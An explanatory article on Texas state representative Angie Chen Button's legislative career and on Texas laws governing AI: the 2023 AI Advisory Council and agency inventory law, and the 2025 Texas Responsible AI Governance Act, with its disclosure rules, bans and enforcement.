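# Angie Chen Button and Texas state policy on government use of AI

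## Angie Chen Button's career and work on technology and jobs

Angie Chen Button is an accountant and Republican politician who has represented District 112 in the Texas House of Representatives since January 2009. The district, in Dallas County, covers parts of Garland, Richardson and several neighboring suburbs. Button was a joint author of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), the 2025 law that regulates the use of AI systems in Texas. She did not sit on the AI Advisory Council, a temporary body that the legislature set up in 2023. Rep. Giovanni Capriglione and Sen. Tan Parker led that council, according to Dallas Innovates' *Learning Before Legislating in Texas’ AI Advisory Council*. Much of Button's legislative work concerned trade, taxes, small business and jobs.

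Button, a native of Taipei, grew up in a family of seven who shared a one-room hut of about 300 square feet with no kitchen or running water, according to the official House biography reprinted in Texas Policy Research's *State Rep. Angie Chen Button*. She earned an accounting degree at National Taiwan University and two master's degrees at the University of Texas at Dallas. She joined Texas Instruments, the Dallas chipmaker, in 1981, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Angie Button*. She worked there for 35 years, first as an auditor and later selling American products overseas, according to her campaign's *Meet Angie*. For part of that time she also served in the House. Texas legislators are paid $7,200 a year, and many keep another job. Before running for the House, she also sat on the board of Dallas Area Rapid Transit, the regional transit agency.

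Voters first elected Button in November 2008, after the incumbent, Fred Hill, retired. By 2015 she chaired the Economic and Small Business Development Committee, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex's page *Angie Button 2015*, and her campaign describes her as the first woman to chair it. In 2019 she chaired Urban Affairs. The Dallas Regional Chamber's *2023 Austin Fly In Committee Assignments* lists her as chair of International Relations and Economic Development, and the Texas House of Representatives' *Committee Assignment by Member Name* lists her as chair of Trade, Workforce and Economic Development for the 2025 session. She also sat on House Administration and on Ways and Means, which handles tax bills, that year.

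### How a Texas bill becomes law

The Texas Legislature has a House of 150 members and a Senate of 31. Its regular session lasts 140 days and begins in January of each odd-numbered year, so many bills die because time runs out rather than because members vote them down. Button's House Bill 1268, which would have created a state grant program for small technology firms, ran out of time in 2025. FastDemocracy's *HB 1268* lists each step in the bill's history.

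Button filed HB 1268 on November 13, 2024, two months before the session opened. The bill had its first reading on March 10, when the House heard its caption and the speaker referred it to the Trade, Workforce and Economic Development Committee, which Button chaired. The committee took testimony on March 19 and approved a rewritten version, called a substitute, a week later. The bill then went to the Calendars Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor and when.

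The House debated the bill on second reading on April 15, rejecting one amendment and adopting another. It passed the bill on third reading the next day. FastDemocracy lists two House votes, 118 to 25 and 116 to 29, and Button voted yes in both.

A bill then has to repeat most of these steps in the other chamber. The Senate received HB 1268 on April 16 but did not refer it to a committee until May 9, the last entry in the bill's history. Both chambers must approve the same text, so if the Senate had passed the bill with changes, the House would have had to accept them or send negotiators to a conference committee. Once both chambers approve a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

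Members can attach their names to a bill in several ways, with very different amounts of power. The author files the bill, presents it in committee and on the floor, and takes the lead on which amendments to accept. Joint authors are the few members whom the author lets share that title. Coauthors add their names in support. The heading of *H.B. No. 1268* lists Button first, then four joint authors (Hull, Lujan, González of El Paso and Fairly), with the coauthors included under "et al." A joint author may have negotiated half the bill or done little beyond signing on, and the heading does not show which. Button was a joint author of TRAIGA, so her title alone does not show how much she contributed to it.

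In 2025 Button, a certified public accountant, was the House sponsor of Senate Bill 262, on the requirements for practicing as a public accountant. A sponsor carries a bill in the second chamber after the first has passed it. Button had filed a House bill with the same caption, HB 1757, but the Senate version advanced instead.

A committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and when they come up for a vote, and a bill that never gets a hearing usually goes no further. In the 2025 session, Button's committee received 396 measures and voted out 139 of them, about 35 percent, over 18 meetings, according to Texas Policy Research's *House Committee on Trade, Workforce and Economic Development*. The chair isn't responsible for all the rest, because some legislators drop their own bills or put their effort into a matching Senate bill.

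### Small business, job training and semiconductors

Button proposed HB 1268's grant program in two successive sessions. The federal government gives seed money to small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programs. Eleven federal agencies fund them, and only for-profit firms with 500 employees or fewer can apply. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, Button told the committee that more than half of the states already match or supplement these awards. Her program would have done the same in Texas through the state's Economic Development and Tourism Office.

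To qualify, a company had to be incorporated in Texas, have its headquarters or a factory there, or have more than half of its employees living there. It also had to have already won the federal award. Button's original text included "phase zero" grants for firms that had only applied for federal money, but the committee's substitute removed those grants. A company could receive one grant a year and up to five for each phase of the federal process. The bill did not guarantee any money, and the office would not have had to run the program in a year when the legislature appropriated nothing for it.

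The first attempt, House Bill 2466 of 2023, got further. The House passed it on April 26, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) lists Button as author and West as Senate sponsor. A Senate committee approved a revised version in May. On May 22 the bill appeared on the Senate's intent calendar, the list of bills that senators may bring up for debate, and Plural Policy's *HB 2466* shows no passage after that. A Senate bill with the same caption also stalled in 2025. FastDemocracy's *SB 209* shows it going on and off the intent calendar in April and May. The House approved Button's program twice, by a wide margin in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate both times. The legislative histories do not record why.

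Other 2025 bills touch on technology, training or the workforce. The table draws on two LegiPlex pages, *Angie Button 2025* and *Angie Chen Button 2025*.

| Bill | Subject | Button's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 112 | A science park district in certain counties | Author | Passed the House on May 13; did not reach the governor |
| HB 3976 | Waiver of license renewal fees for college instructors in high-demand fields | Author | Left House committee on May 5; did not reach the governor |
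| HB 4022 | The Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology, and Innovation Act | Joint author | No recorded vote in either chamber |
| HB 120 | Career and technical education in public schools | Joint author | Became law; governor acted on June 20 |
| HB 127 | Protection of universities from foreign adversaries; theft of trade secrets | Coauthor | Became law; governor acted on June 20 |
| SB 262 | Requirements to practice public accountancy | House sponsor | Became law; governor acted on May 8 |

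The three bills in the table that became law were ones Button supported or carried for someone else. HB 120 has the most to do with job training. It covers career and technology courses, their funding, and the workforce reporting that supports them. The bills Button authored, HB 112 and HB 3976, both failed, as HB 1268 had earlier.

On small business, the Angie Chen Button campaign's *Issues* page credits Button with saving Texas companies hundreds of millions of dollars by keeping unemployment insurance rates in check after the COVID-19 pandemic struck. The page names no bill, so the claim is hard to test.

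In an online discussion with the Texas Association of Business, Button backed funding for the CHIPS for America Act, Sen. John Cornyn's plan to subsidize semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, while Congress was negotiating over the money. Greer reports in *A Conversation with Rep. Angie Chen Button* that she wanted Congress to release the money faster because of conflict and uncertainty in rival countries. The association was concerned about supply because Taiwan made 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Texas had attracted $47 billion of investment related to chipmaking in a single month.

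The same discussion also covered Chapter 313, a state program of tax breaks for companies that made large investments. Button argued that a business-friendly tax structure brings money and jobs to Texas communities. HB 4022, in the table above, concerned the law that replaced Chapter 313.

Button also worked on Texas's economic ties with Taiwan. In July 2024 she joined a delegation led by Gov. Greg Abbott that met President Lai Ching-te, on a trip that included the opening of a Texas office in Taipei. She returned in January 2026 to encourage Taiwanese companies to invest in Texas. FTV News' *Taiwan-born Texas state representative returns to Taiwan to encourage investment* (2026) put trade between Texas and Taiwan at more than $20 billion and quoted Button's hope that "whatever's good for Texas, will be good for Taiwan." She mostly advised business owners to persist once they had decided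 to come.

### AI and Button's committee

Button's committee covered commerce, consumer protection, workforce training, labor relations and small business, along with cooperation between the state and "the scientific and technological community." An AI bill on hiring or consumer protection could plausibly have been sent there. But the count of 396 measures is not broken down by subject, so it does not show how many, if any, concerned AI.

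Button's committee oversaw the Texas Workforce Commission and the state's economic development office. Government use of AI fit more naturally under another House committee, Delivery of Government Efficiency, which oversaw the Department of Information Resources, the agency that sets technology policy for Texas government.

The studies that the House planned for 2026 show the division of labor more clearly. Between sessions, the speaker gives each committee a list of topics to examine, known as interim charges (Cave, *House interim charges announced*, 2026). The Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Committee Charges* (2026) asked Button's committee to study supply chains, fraud in workforce and economic development programs, and child care, and asked a subcommittee to study skills gaps and job training. None of these charges mentions AI.

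Other committees did get AI topics:

- Delivery of Government Efficiency was to study how the state can use technology, "including artificial intelligence," to detect fraud and waste.
- House Public Health was to examine the risks of AI in health care, according to the National Law Review.
- The Senate Economic Development Committee was to study the effect of AI on the Texas workforce.

The Senate assignment covers the AI question closest to Button's own subject, and the House gave her committee no equivalent. Her committee and the Delivery of Government Efficiency committee both had a charge on fraud, but only the latter's refers to AI. Data centers, which also affect economic development, went to State Affairs. The speaker assigns the charges, so this list is not evidence of a chair's priorities.

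Button's committee held a hearing on its charges on August 26, 2026, and heard only invited witnesses. The Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) lists no item on AI. The item closest to technology was a review of House Bill 2963, a 2025 law on the repair of digital electronic equipment.

Button makes no statement about AI in her campaign's issues page or biography, Greer's account, or the FTV News report, but she may have made one in House recordings, candidate questionnaires or social media posts.

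### The election of November 2026

Button won a ninth term in November 2024, defeating the Democrat Averie Bishop with 54 percent of the vote. In *Texas Rep. Button elected to ninth term, beating challenger Bishop*, Rice called the race competitive and noted that Button had survived several earlier challenges. Button campaigned on her record of supporting small businesses and working with Democrats.

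On November 3, 2026, Button lost the seat to Zach Herbert, a Democrat, by about eight percentage points in the returns published that week. Herbert is a lawyer who served in the Marine Corps from 2010 to 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Zach Herbert*. *Red To Blue* (Davis, 2026), a post in a newsletter that openly favors the Democrats, describes a campaign that emphasized character more than positions. Herbert's website focused on education, workers' rights, economic opportunity and health care.

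The defeat was part of a statewide swing. Democrats held 62 of the 150 House seats before the election and needed 14 more for a majority. Downey (2026), in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*, reported that by the following afternoon the Associated Press had called 11 Republican-held seats for Democrats, and Republican incumbents had conceded three others. Democrats also led in at least seven more districts. If those leads held, the new House would have 83 Democrats and 67 Republicans.

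Voters also replaced two Republican incumbents, electing Gina Hinojosa over Governor Abbott and Vikki Goodwin over Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick. The lieutenant governor presides over the Senate, where Republicans kept their majority, so bills in 2027 will need votes from both parties to become law.

The House will also have a new speaker, and therefore new committee chairs. Senfronia Thompson, a Houston Democrat who has served in the legislature since 1973, said within days that she had the votes for the post (Guo, 2026, *Senfronia Thompson says she has votes to be Texas House speaker*). Button's term ends on January 12, 2027 (Ballotpedia, *Angie Chen Button*), the day the next regular session opens.

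## The 2023 law that created an AI council and an inventory of agency systems

House Bill 2060, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2023, required state agencies to list the automated systems they used in making decisions. It also set up the seven-member AI Advisory Council to study those lists and advise the legislature. Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, a Southlake Republican, wrote the bill. Button voted for it but was not one of its authors.

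### Agency AI before the law

Texas encouraged its agencies to use AI before it had a way to track how they used it. A 2019 law, Senate Bill 64, urged them to consider the technology. When jobless claims overwhelmed the Texas Workforce Commission in March 2020, it turned to a chatbot named Larry. By 2022, more than a third of state agencies used AI in some form, according to a Department of Information Resources (DIR) report cited in Undark's *In Texas, Use of AI in Government Comes Under Scrutiny* (2024).

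Many of the uses were routine, such as translating text into English, transcribing speech at call centers, looking for fraud and protecting networks. DIR had run a center since 2020 to help agencies adopt AI, but participation was voluntary. Agencies had to check that their technology met the state's safety requirements, but they did not have to disclose what they used or how.

According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 2060 for senators, lawmakers had "very few oversight tools" to ensure that agencies developed these systems responsibly. It cites Larry as a success that helped clear a backlog of claims, so the bill was not a response to a failure there. Capriglione was enthusiastic about AI in government and wanted agencies to go well beyond chatbots, but he also told the reporter, "We're gonna have to set some rules."

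### How the bill passed and how Button voted

Capriglione's bill drew little opposition. The House State Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 11 votes to 0, with two members absent. Nobody testified on it, according to the House Research Organization's *Creating the artificial intelligence advisory council* (2023), an analysis prepared for House members before the floor debate. Texas 2036, a nonprofit policy group, and the Texas Association of Manufacturers registered in favor, and one man registered against. Critics' only objection in the analysis was that a new state body was not necessarily the best way to address concerns about AI in government.

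The House passed the bill on April 20, 2023, by 137 votes to 10, and the Senate passed it on May 24 by 30 to 1. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority that a Texas bill needs to take effect immediately. The bill became law on June 13, according to BillTrack50's *HB2060* (2023).

Button was not a coauthor of the bill. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2023) lists it as "by Capriglione, Slawson, Lalani, Cook, and Plesa," with no "et al." to indicate other names. BillTrack50 adds only two senators, Tan Parker and Judith Zaffirini. Four of the seven legislators are Republicans and three are Democrats. Button was not on the State Affairs Committee either, so her only recorded action on the bill was the vote on April 20.

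Button voted yes on HB 2060. Two colleagues filed statements about the vote, one to say that he had meant to vote no, but Button filed none. Her vote is weak evidence of what she thought about AI, because she voted yes in all 23 recorded votes on legislation that the House took that day up to and including HB 2060.

### The seven seats

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060*, the final text of the law, gave the House and the Senate one seat each on the council and made those two members the co-chairs. Speaker Dade Phelan appointed Capriglione, and Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick appointed Parker, who had carried the bill in the Senate. Button could not have co-chaired the council, because Capriglione held the only House seat.

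A third seat went to DIR's executive director, Amanda Crawford, as Industry Insider, a publication on government technology, reported. Governor Abbott filled the other four, which the law reserved for particular kinds of expertise:

- an academic specializing in ethics
- an academic specializing in AI systems
- an expert on how law enforcement uses AI
- an expert in constitutional and legal rights

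Governor Greg Abbott appointed John Bash, Mark Stone, Dean Teffer and Angela Wilkins to the council, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that welcomed the appointments. Members received no pay or reimbursement for expenses, and the Texas Department of Information Resources provided administrative support. The council met when its co-chairs called a meeting.

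The council's duties were to assess whether Texas needed a code of ethics for AI in state government, review the agencies' inventory reports, and recommend steps that agencies could take without a new law. It could not order an agency to do anything.

### Which systems counted

To count as an AI system under the law, a system must be able to take in data about its surroundings and interpret it to act, or to imitate intelligent behavior, in pursuit of a goal. It must also be able to learn and adapt by analyzing how its earlier actions affected those surroundings. The second requirement is demanding because a lot of AI software learns from data before an agency buys it and does not change afterward.

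The law required the council to monitor AI systems in general, but the inventory covered "automated decision systems." These are algorithms, with or without machine learning, that analyze data and either reach the government's "decisions, judgments, or conclusions" themselves or help officials reach them. The inventory could therefore include software that the council did not have to monitor, such as a fixed formula that ranks benefit applications for review. It could also miss some AI systems, since an advanced chatbot that only drafts press releases probably would not qualify.

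The law also distinguished between two kinds of automated system. An automated final decision system makes decisions without human intervention, while an automated support decision system gives information to a person who then decides. Software that rejects an application is a final system. If it only recommends rejection to a caseworker, it is a support system, even if the caseworker agrees every time. Agencies had to report which kind they had and which decisions it affected, but not how often staff overruled it. Samantha Shorey, who studies automation at the University of Texas at Austin, was wary of using AI in decisions such as who qualifies for social benefits or how long someone stays on parole.

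### What an agency had to disclose: the example of Larry

Agencies in the executive and legislative branches had until July 1, 2024, to report every automated decision system they were developing, using or buying. Courts and local governments did not have to report. The reports went to DIR, the council and the House and Senate committees in charge of state agency technology, and the law did not require anyone to publish them.

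The Workforce Commission's chatbot, Larry, is an example of what the requirements meant in practice. The agency named it after one of its former heads, Larry Temple, who had died a year earlier. Users typed questions about unemployment claims, and the software picked the best match from answers that staff had written in advance, rather than composing replies as ChatGPT does. Larry answered more than 21 million questions before Larry 2.0 replaced it in March 2023.

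HB 2060 took effect three months after that, so any entry in the 2024 inventory would have described the newer version. As an illustration, the table applies the law's nine items to the original Larry. The information in the right-hand column comes from Undark's article, not from anything the commission filed.

| Item in the inventory report | The original Larry |
|---|---|
| Name and vendor | "Larry"; no vendor named |
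| Capabilities, including foreseeable ones beyond the planned use, and the impact of any independent decisions | Matched questions to prewritten answers |
| Types of data the system takes in | Users' questions about unemployment cases |
| How that data is generated, collected and processed | Users typed the questions; language software interpreted them |
| Types of data the system is likely to generate | Not described |
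| Whether a third party has tested it, it has a known bias, or it is untested for bias | Not described |
| Purpose, decisions involved, final or support system, intended benefits | Helping Texans sign up for unemployment benefits |
| Security, storage and any sharing of data | Not described |
| Costs, savings and sources of funding | Not described |

The article explains well enough what Larry did, but not who was paid, how much, whether anyone checked the answers for bias, or what happened to the questions people typed. An inventory entry would have had to address all of that.

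It isn't clear, though, that an agency had to list a chatbot like Larry. Larry gave information to the public, while other parts of the commission's process settled the claims, so the commission could have argued that the chatbot neither made nor supported a governmental decision. On a broader reading of the definition, choosing which answer a claimant sees is a "judgment." The law didn't assign anyone to settle such questions, although it required the council to set the form and contents of the reports by March 1, 2024. An agency that read the definition narrowly could have left out the kind of tool that the Senate analysis used to introduce the bill.

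The item on bias was also easy to satisfy. An agency could report that a system was untested and still comply, because the law required disclosure, not testing. The item had no obvious category for a system tested by the agency's own staff. Larry could have been biased even without making decisions. If it misread questions from people with limited English more often than other people's, they would have received more wrong answers, and a wrong answer about a deadline can cost someone money. An outside test would have checked for this kind of problem.

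The risks are greater for systems that assess people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs the Center for Technology Responsibility at Brown University, warned that AI systems tend to absorb the bias in past data. Federal investigators were already examining a Pennsylvania county's child welfare model over allegations that it discriminated against parents with disabilities.

The final law required agencies to report less about residents' rights than the summary given to senators had described. That summary, the Senate analysis, says agencies had to report a system's potential impact on constitutional and legal rights. Under the enrolled text, the council had to review the effect on rights, and agencies had to describe only the impact of decisions a system made independently. For a system that only advised staff, the council would have had to work out the effect on rights from the agency's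 account of the system's purpose and data.

### The hearings and the results

The council held its first working meeting on March 21, 2024. The three-hour session included invited testimony from four agencies, including DIR and the Department of Transportation. The Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024), a press release from Parker's office, described the meeting as a significant step forward in the oversight of agency AI.

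Both co-chairs left the session planning legislation. Parker had at least seven or eight ideas for bills and Capriglione had 10 or a dozen, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024). Capriglione was struck by an agency that had used AI to cut invoice processing from two or three weeks to 13 seconds, and he said the new method was also more accurate. The comparison probably overstates the time AI saved on the work itself, since invoices presumably spent most of those weeks waiting for someone to pick them up.

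More hearings followed in May and June. DeShong's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories* lists 11 agencies that testified across the three months, and the Tribune's account adds the Workforce Commission. The six agencies at the June meeting were the state's police and prison agencies, its insurance regulator, the attorney general's office, and the agencies responsible for child protection and for health and social services, according to TAHP's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council Meeting 06.06.24* (2024), a notice from the state's health insurance trade group.

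On July 25 the council held a hearing on large cities, which the inventory did not cover. Dallas's representatives included its chief data officer, Brita Andercheck. The City of Dallas' *Participation in State Legislative AI Advisory Council Hearing* (2024) describes the council's task as investigating AI development and finding areas for legislation. That description is broader than the law's focus on state agencies.

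By fall 2024, the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) had results from the inventory. It scheduled an overview of them as part of a conference session on October 23, according to DIR's *AI in Texas* (2024). The session's description does not include the number of agencies that replied or the number of systems they listed.

The law required the council to report to the legislature by December 1, 2024. The report had to summarize the inventory findings and the advice of national bodies on government AI, and assess how agencies' use of AI affected Texans' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. It also had to recommend any policies needed to protect privacy, prevent unfair discrimination and teach workers about AI.

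The council had to assess whether the state needed a code of ethics, and in 2025 the legislature passed a bill by Parker that required DIR to write one. This sequence is consistent with the council having recommended a code, but does not prove that it did.

The law abolished the council on January 1, 2025, two weeks before the next regular session opened.

### How much the exercise could reveal

Under HB 2060, agencies described their own systems. An agency that bought software from a vendor might not know how it worked or what data it was trained on, and one that had skipped testing had little reason to emphasize the risks. The law gave the council no auditors and set no penalty for an incomplete report. It only required agencies to disclose whether an independent party had tested a system. Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, favored a stricter approach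 in which several outside experts examine a system's data and decision process.

Supporters thought that disclosure was valuable in itself. Texas 2036, which had registered in favor of the bill, singled out the testing requirement as notable in *The AI Advisory Council*. More broadly, supporters argued that the legislature lacked even basic information about agencies' use of AI, since many agencies had no connection to DIR's support program. A self-reported list is a reasonable way to start when no list exists. The hearings also let council members question officials in person, which partly made up for the lack of an audit.

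HB 2060 required the inventory only once. It did not require agencies to report a system bought in August 2024 or to update their reports when a system changed. Because AI changes quickly, a list from July 2024 would have lost much of its value within a year or two. The chatbot Larry, for example, was replaced about three years after its launch.

Supporters presented the council's short life as an advantage because it would finish its task and close. That also answered critics who doubted the need for a new state body. But it did not explain why the inventory had to end too, since agencies could have kept sending lists to DIR without a council. The legislature adopted this approach in 2025, when it made AI systems part of the information that agencies regularly report to DIR. Another proposal that year would have brought back a seven-member council much like the first, with a report due in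 December 2026. The proposal's text on LegiPlex (2025) reserves a seat for "an expert on ethics" without requiring an academic.

The council could only make recommendations, so an agency could have kept using a system even if the council had found that it treated people unfairly. The House Research Organization's summary of supporters' arguments describes the report as a tool to inform oversight by the legislature and the executive branch, both of which already had the power to act. Governor Abbott emphasized the council itself more when he signed the bill, saying it would study and monitor agency AI to protect Texans' privacy and civil liberties.

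The council's advice was more likely to matter because its co-chairs, Capriglione and Parker, were legislators who could file bills based on what they heard, without waiting for someone else to take up the recommendations. But this also made the council's influence depend heavily on the two of them, who had written and carried the law that created it.

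## The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025

Angie Chen Button was a joint author of House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), with Greg Bonnen, Angelia Orr and Salman Bhojani. The bill's author, Giovanni Capriglione, had also written the 2023 law that created the AI Advisory Council. TRAIGA requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and bans some government uses of it. It also forbids companies to build or use AI for a short list of harmful purposes. The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

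### Button's name and votes

The heading of the House-passed version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* lists Button second, after Capriglione. It does not show how much of the bill she wrote or why she signed it.

Eight Republicans and four Democrats authored or sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149*. Besides the author and joint authors, Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* lists five coauthors, a Senate sponsor (Charles Schwertner, a Georgetown Republican) and a Senate cosponsor.

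Button offered no floor amendments. LegiScan lists two in the House, both by Capriglione, and three in the Senate, all by Schwertner. She did not sit on the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which rewrote the bill. The House journal for April 22, 2025, when the bill first reached the floor, contains no remarks by her on it. But the journal mostly records motions and votes, so she may have spoken in the debate.

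The table lists the bill's recorded votes in the House. LegiScan gives only totals for April 23 and May 30.

| Date in 2025 | Question before the House | Result | Button's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Capriglione's first amendment | 147 to 0 | Yes |
| April 22 | Approval on second reading | 137 to 10 | Yes |
| April 23 | Capriglione's second amendment | 147 to 0 | Totals only |
| April 23 | Final House passage | 146 to 3 | Totals only |
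| May 30 | Agreement to the Senate's changes | 121 to 17 | Totals only |

The April 22 amendment replaced more than a page of the committee's text with one sentence banning AI systems built or used with the "sole intent" of infringing people's rights under the U.S. Constitution.

### From House Bill 1709 to House Bill 149

In 2024, a temporary House select committee that did not include Button studied AI. Witnesses before that committee and the Delivery of Government Efficiency committee warned that unchecked AI systems could compromise private data, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 for senators.

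The first version of the act, House Bill 1709, dates from December 23, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149) including consumer protection measures*. The bill focused on "high-risk" systems, which weigh heavily in decisions such as hiring and lending. Private companies that built or used such systems would have had to guard against discrimination and assess the risks. A national report cited in Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* found that the original bill closely resembled broader proposals in other states.

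Technology companies and free-market groups fought HB 1709 hard. Capriglione filed a narrower bill, HB 149, on March 14, 2025. *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), by TCAI, a group that campaigns for AI transparency, described the bill's key elements as largely limited to AI that government agencies develop or use. Texas Policy Research, which favors limited government, still called the filed version "far-reaching and prescriptive." That version included a ban on political viewpoint discrimination by AI and a right for consumers to appeal, neither of which is in the final law.

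The enacted text falls between these descriptions. Most of its bans apply to companies as well as government, but it lacks HB 1709's requirement that companies assess their systems in advance. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, an analysis by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, called the act "business friendly" and contrasted it with Colorado's AI law, which uses similar terms but places far more obligations on companies.

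The House committee approved its rewritten version unanimously, according to the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), which favors limits on lawsuits. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that the work had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reported that Schwertner made a similar case at a Senate committee hearing, presenting the bill as guardrails that would still allow innovation.

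The Senate Business and Commerce Committee approved its own version 11 to 0, according to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025). The full Senate added Schwertner's three amendments and passed the bill 31 to 0 on May 23. A week later the House accepted the changes, with 17 votes against, up from three in April. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22.

### What government must disclose

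The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as enacted, requires government agencies that offer consumers AI systems to disclose, before or during an interaction, that the consumer is interacting with AI. Agencies must do this even when the use of AI would be obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, without design tricks that mislead users, but the agency may put it on a separate page behind a link.

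The act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. Unlike the 2023 law's definition, it does not require a system to learn from the effects of its earlier actions, so it covers many more products. The Texas Workforce Commission's chatbot would very likely need a notice today, though it was unclear whether the 2023 inventory covered such a tool.

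The disclosure rule has a large gap, however, because it covers only systems that interact with people. An agency must provide a notice for a chatbot that gives opening hours. But if its software ranks benefit applications and a caseworker then writes to the applicants, this rule does not require the agency to mention the software, even though the ranking can affect who gets help.

Under a separate rule, a health care provider that uses AI in connection with a service or treatment must tell the patient by the day the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The rule does not mention government, so it may also cover private doctors and hospitals.

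Another provision could weaken these duties. A state agency does not have to take an action the act requires in any year when the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for it. The agency must then report this in its next budget request and estimate the cost. An agency could argue that it need not post AI notices until it gets the money. The provision covers only duties to act, so it would not excuse an agency from obeying a ban.

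### What government may not do

TRAIGA bans government entities from using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics in ways that can lead to unfair treatment. The ban covers a score that may lead to any of the following:

- worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the original behavior
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior
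- a violation of a constitutional or other legal right

A city that used residents' overdue library books to decide who got public housing first would be a fairly clear example of social scoring. A fraud score that an agency gives benefit claims based on past claims is a harder case, because the score and the treatment belong to the same setting. The question is then whether the treatment is justified and proportionate. The government must also have intended to assign a social score or something similar.

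The act bars government entities from developing or using AI to identify a specific person without their consent from biometric data, such as fingerprints or iris scans, or from images gathered online. The ban applies only if gathering the material would infringe a right that the person already has under state or federal law, so it adds a means of enforcement more than a new right to privacy. The definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos and data generated from them, so facial recognition systems that rely on these may fall outside that part of the ban. The part on images gathered online could still cover some of those systems.

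These bans apply to cities and counties as well as state agencies, but not to public universities or hospital districts. TRAIGA also overrides any local rule on the use of AI, so a city could not enforce stricter limits of its own.

### What companies may not do

The act's other bans apply to any "person," which includes companies. Each depends on the developer's or user's intent, and the required intent varies by ban.

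| Prohibited purpose | Intent required |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | The system is developed or used in a way that "intentionally aims" to do so |
| Infringing rights under the U.S. Constitution | "Sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | "Intent" |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" |
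| Sexual text conversations in which the AI poses as a child | Intentional development or distribution |

"Sole intent" is very hard to prove. A company could defend a system that violated constitutional rights by showing that the system also had an ordinary commercial purpose, as almost every commercial product does.

The discrimination rule requires only intent, which unequal results alone are not enough to prove. Suppose a company's hiring software learns from past decisions and rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Under TRAIGA, the attorney general would need evidence that the company meant to discriminate, such as an instruction to favor younger people. Such software often discriminates without anyone intending it to, because it reproduces patterns in its data. Witnesses had warned lawmakers that AI could perpetuate bias, but this part of the act mostly leaves that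 problem to other laws.

Supporters of an intent rule can reply that a developer cannot foresee every result, and that liability for unequal outcomes would push companies to avoid useful products or leave the state. Existing civil rights laws also still apply, and some cover unequal results. This point about existing laws is most convincing for hiring and housing, where such laws are well developed, and less convincing for newer uses of AI where a victim may have no other law to rely on.

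Insurers are exempt from the discrimination rule when insurance laws on unfair practices cover them. A federally insured bank complies with the rule if it follows all banking laws.

TRAIGA also amended an older Texas law on the commercial use of biometric identifiers such as face geometry. An online photo of someone no longer counts as that person's consent to have such data captured, unless the person made the photo public. But companies may still use biometric identifiers to train AI models without following the older law, as long as no one uses the system to identify a specific individual.

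### How enforcement works

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA's main chapter. The process begins when a consumer files a complaint through the attorney general's website. The office may then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information such as a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards.

If the attorney general concludes that someone has broken the law, the office must send a written notice identifying the provisions at issue. The recipient then has 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix, and make any necessary changes to internal policies. If the recipient does all of that, the attorney general cannot sue.

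A company that does not fix the problem faces these civil penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court finds curable
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it finds incurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The daily penalty could quickly become the largest, since thirty days at the maximum rate would cost $1.2 million. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state licensing agency can also suspend or revoke a company's license or fine it up to $100,000.

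A company is not liable if someone else used its system for a banned purpose, or if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. The attorney general cannot collect penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Together with the chance to cure violations, these rules encourage companies to look for problems, but they also make a company unlikely to pay a penalty for a first offense it can fix.

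People harmed by violations of the act cannot sue under it. They can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to investigate, and any penalty goes to the state. The law's effect therefore depends on that office's budget and priorities. The Texas Public Policy Foundation saw the protection from expensive lawsuits and the regulatory certainty it expected from the bill as strengths.

The Texas Civil Justice League disputed the claim that the bill would provide certainty. In *AI*, the league predicted that the bill would produce separate lawsuits against "the villain of the week" instead of rules. It would have preferred that an agency write detailed rules so that companies knew in advance what the law required. The 60-day notice partly addresses this objection, since a company learns what the attorney general thinks it did wrong before it has to defend itself in court. But the notice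 is private, so other companies can't use it to learn how to comply.

Enforcing the disclosure rule against state agencies poses a different problem, because only the attorney general can enforce it and that office normally defends the agencies in court. The act does not provide another enforcer for such cases.

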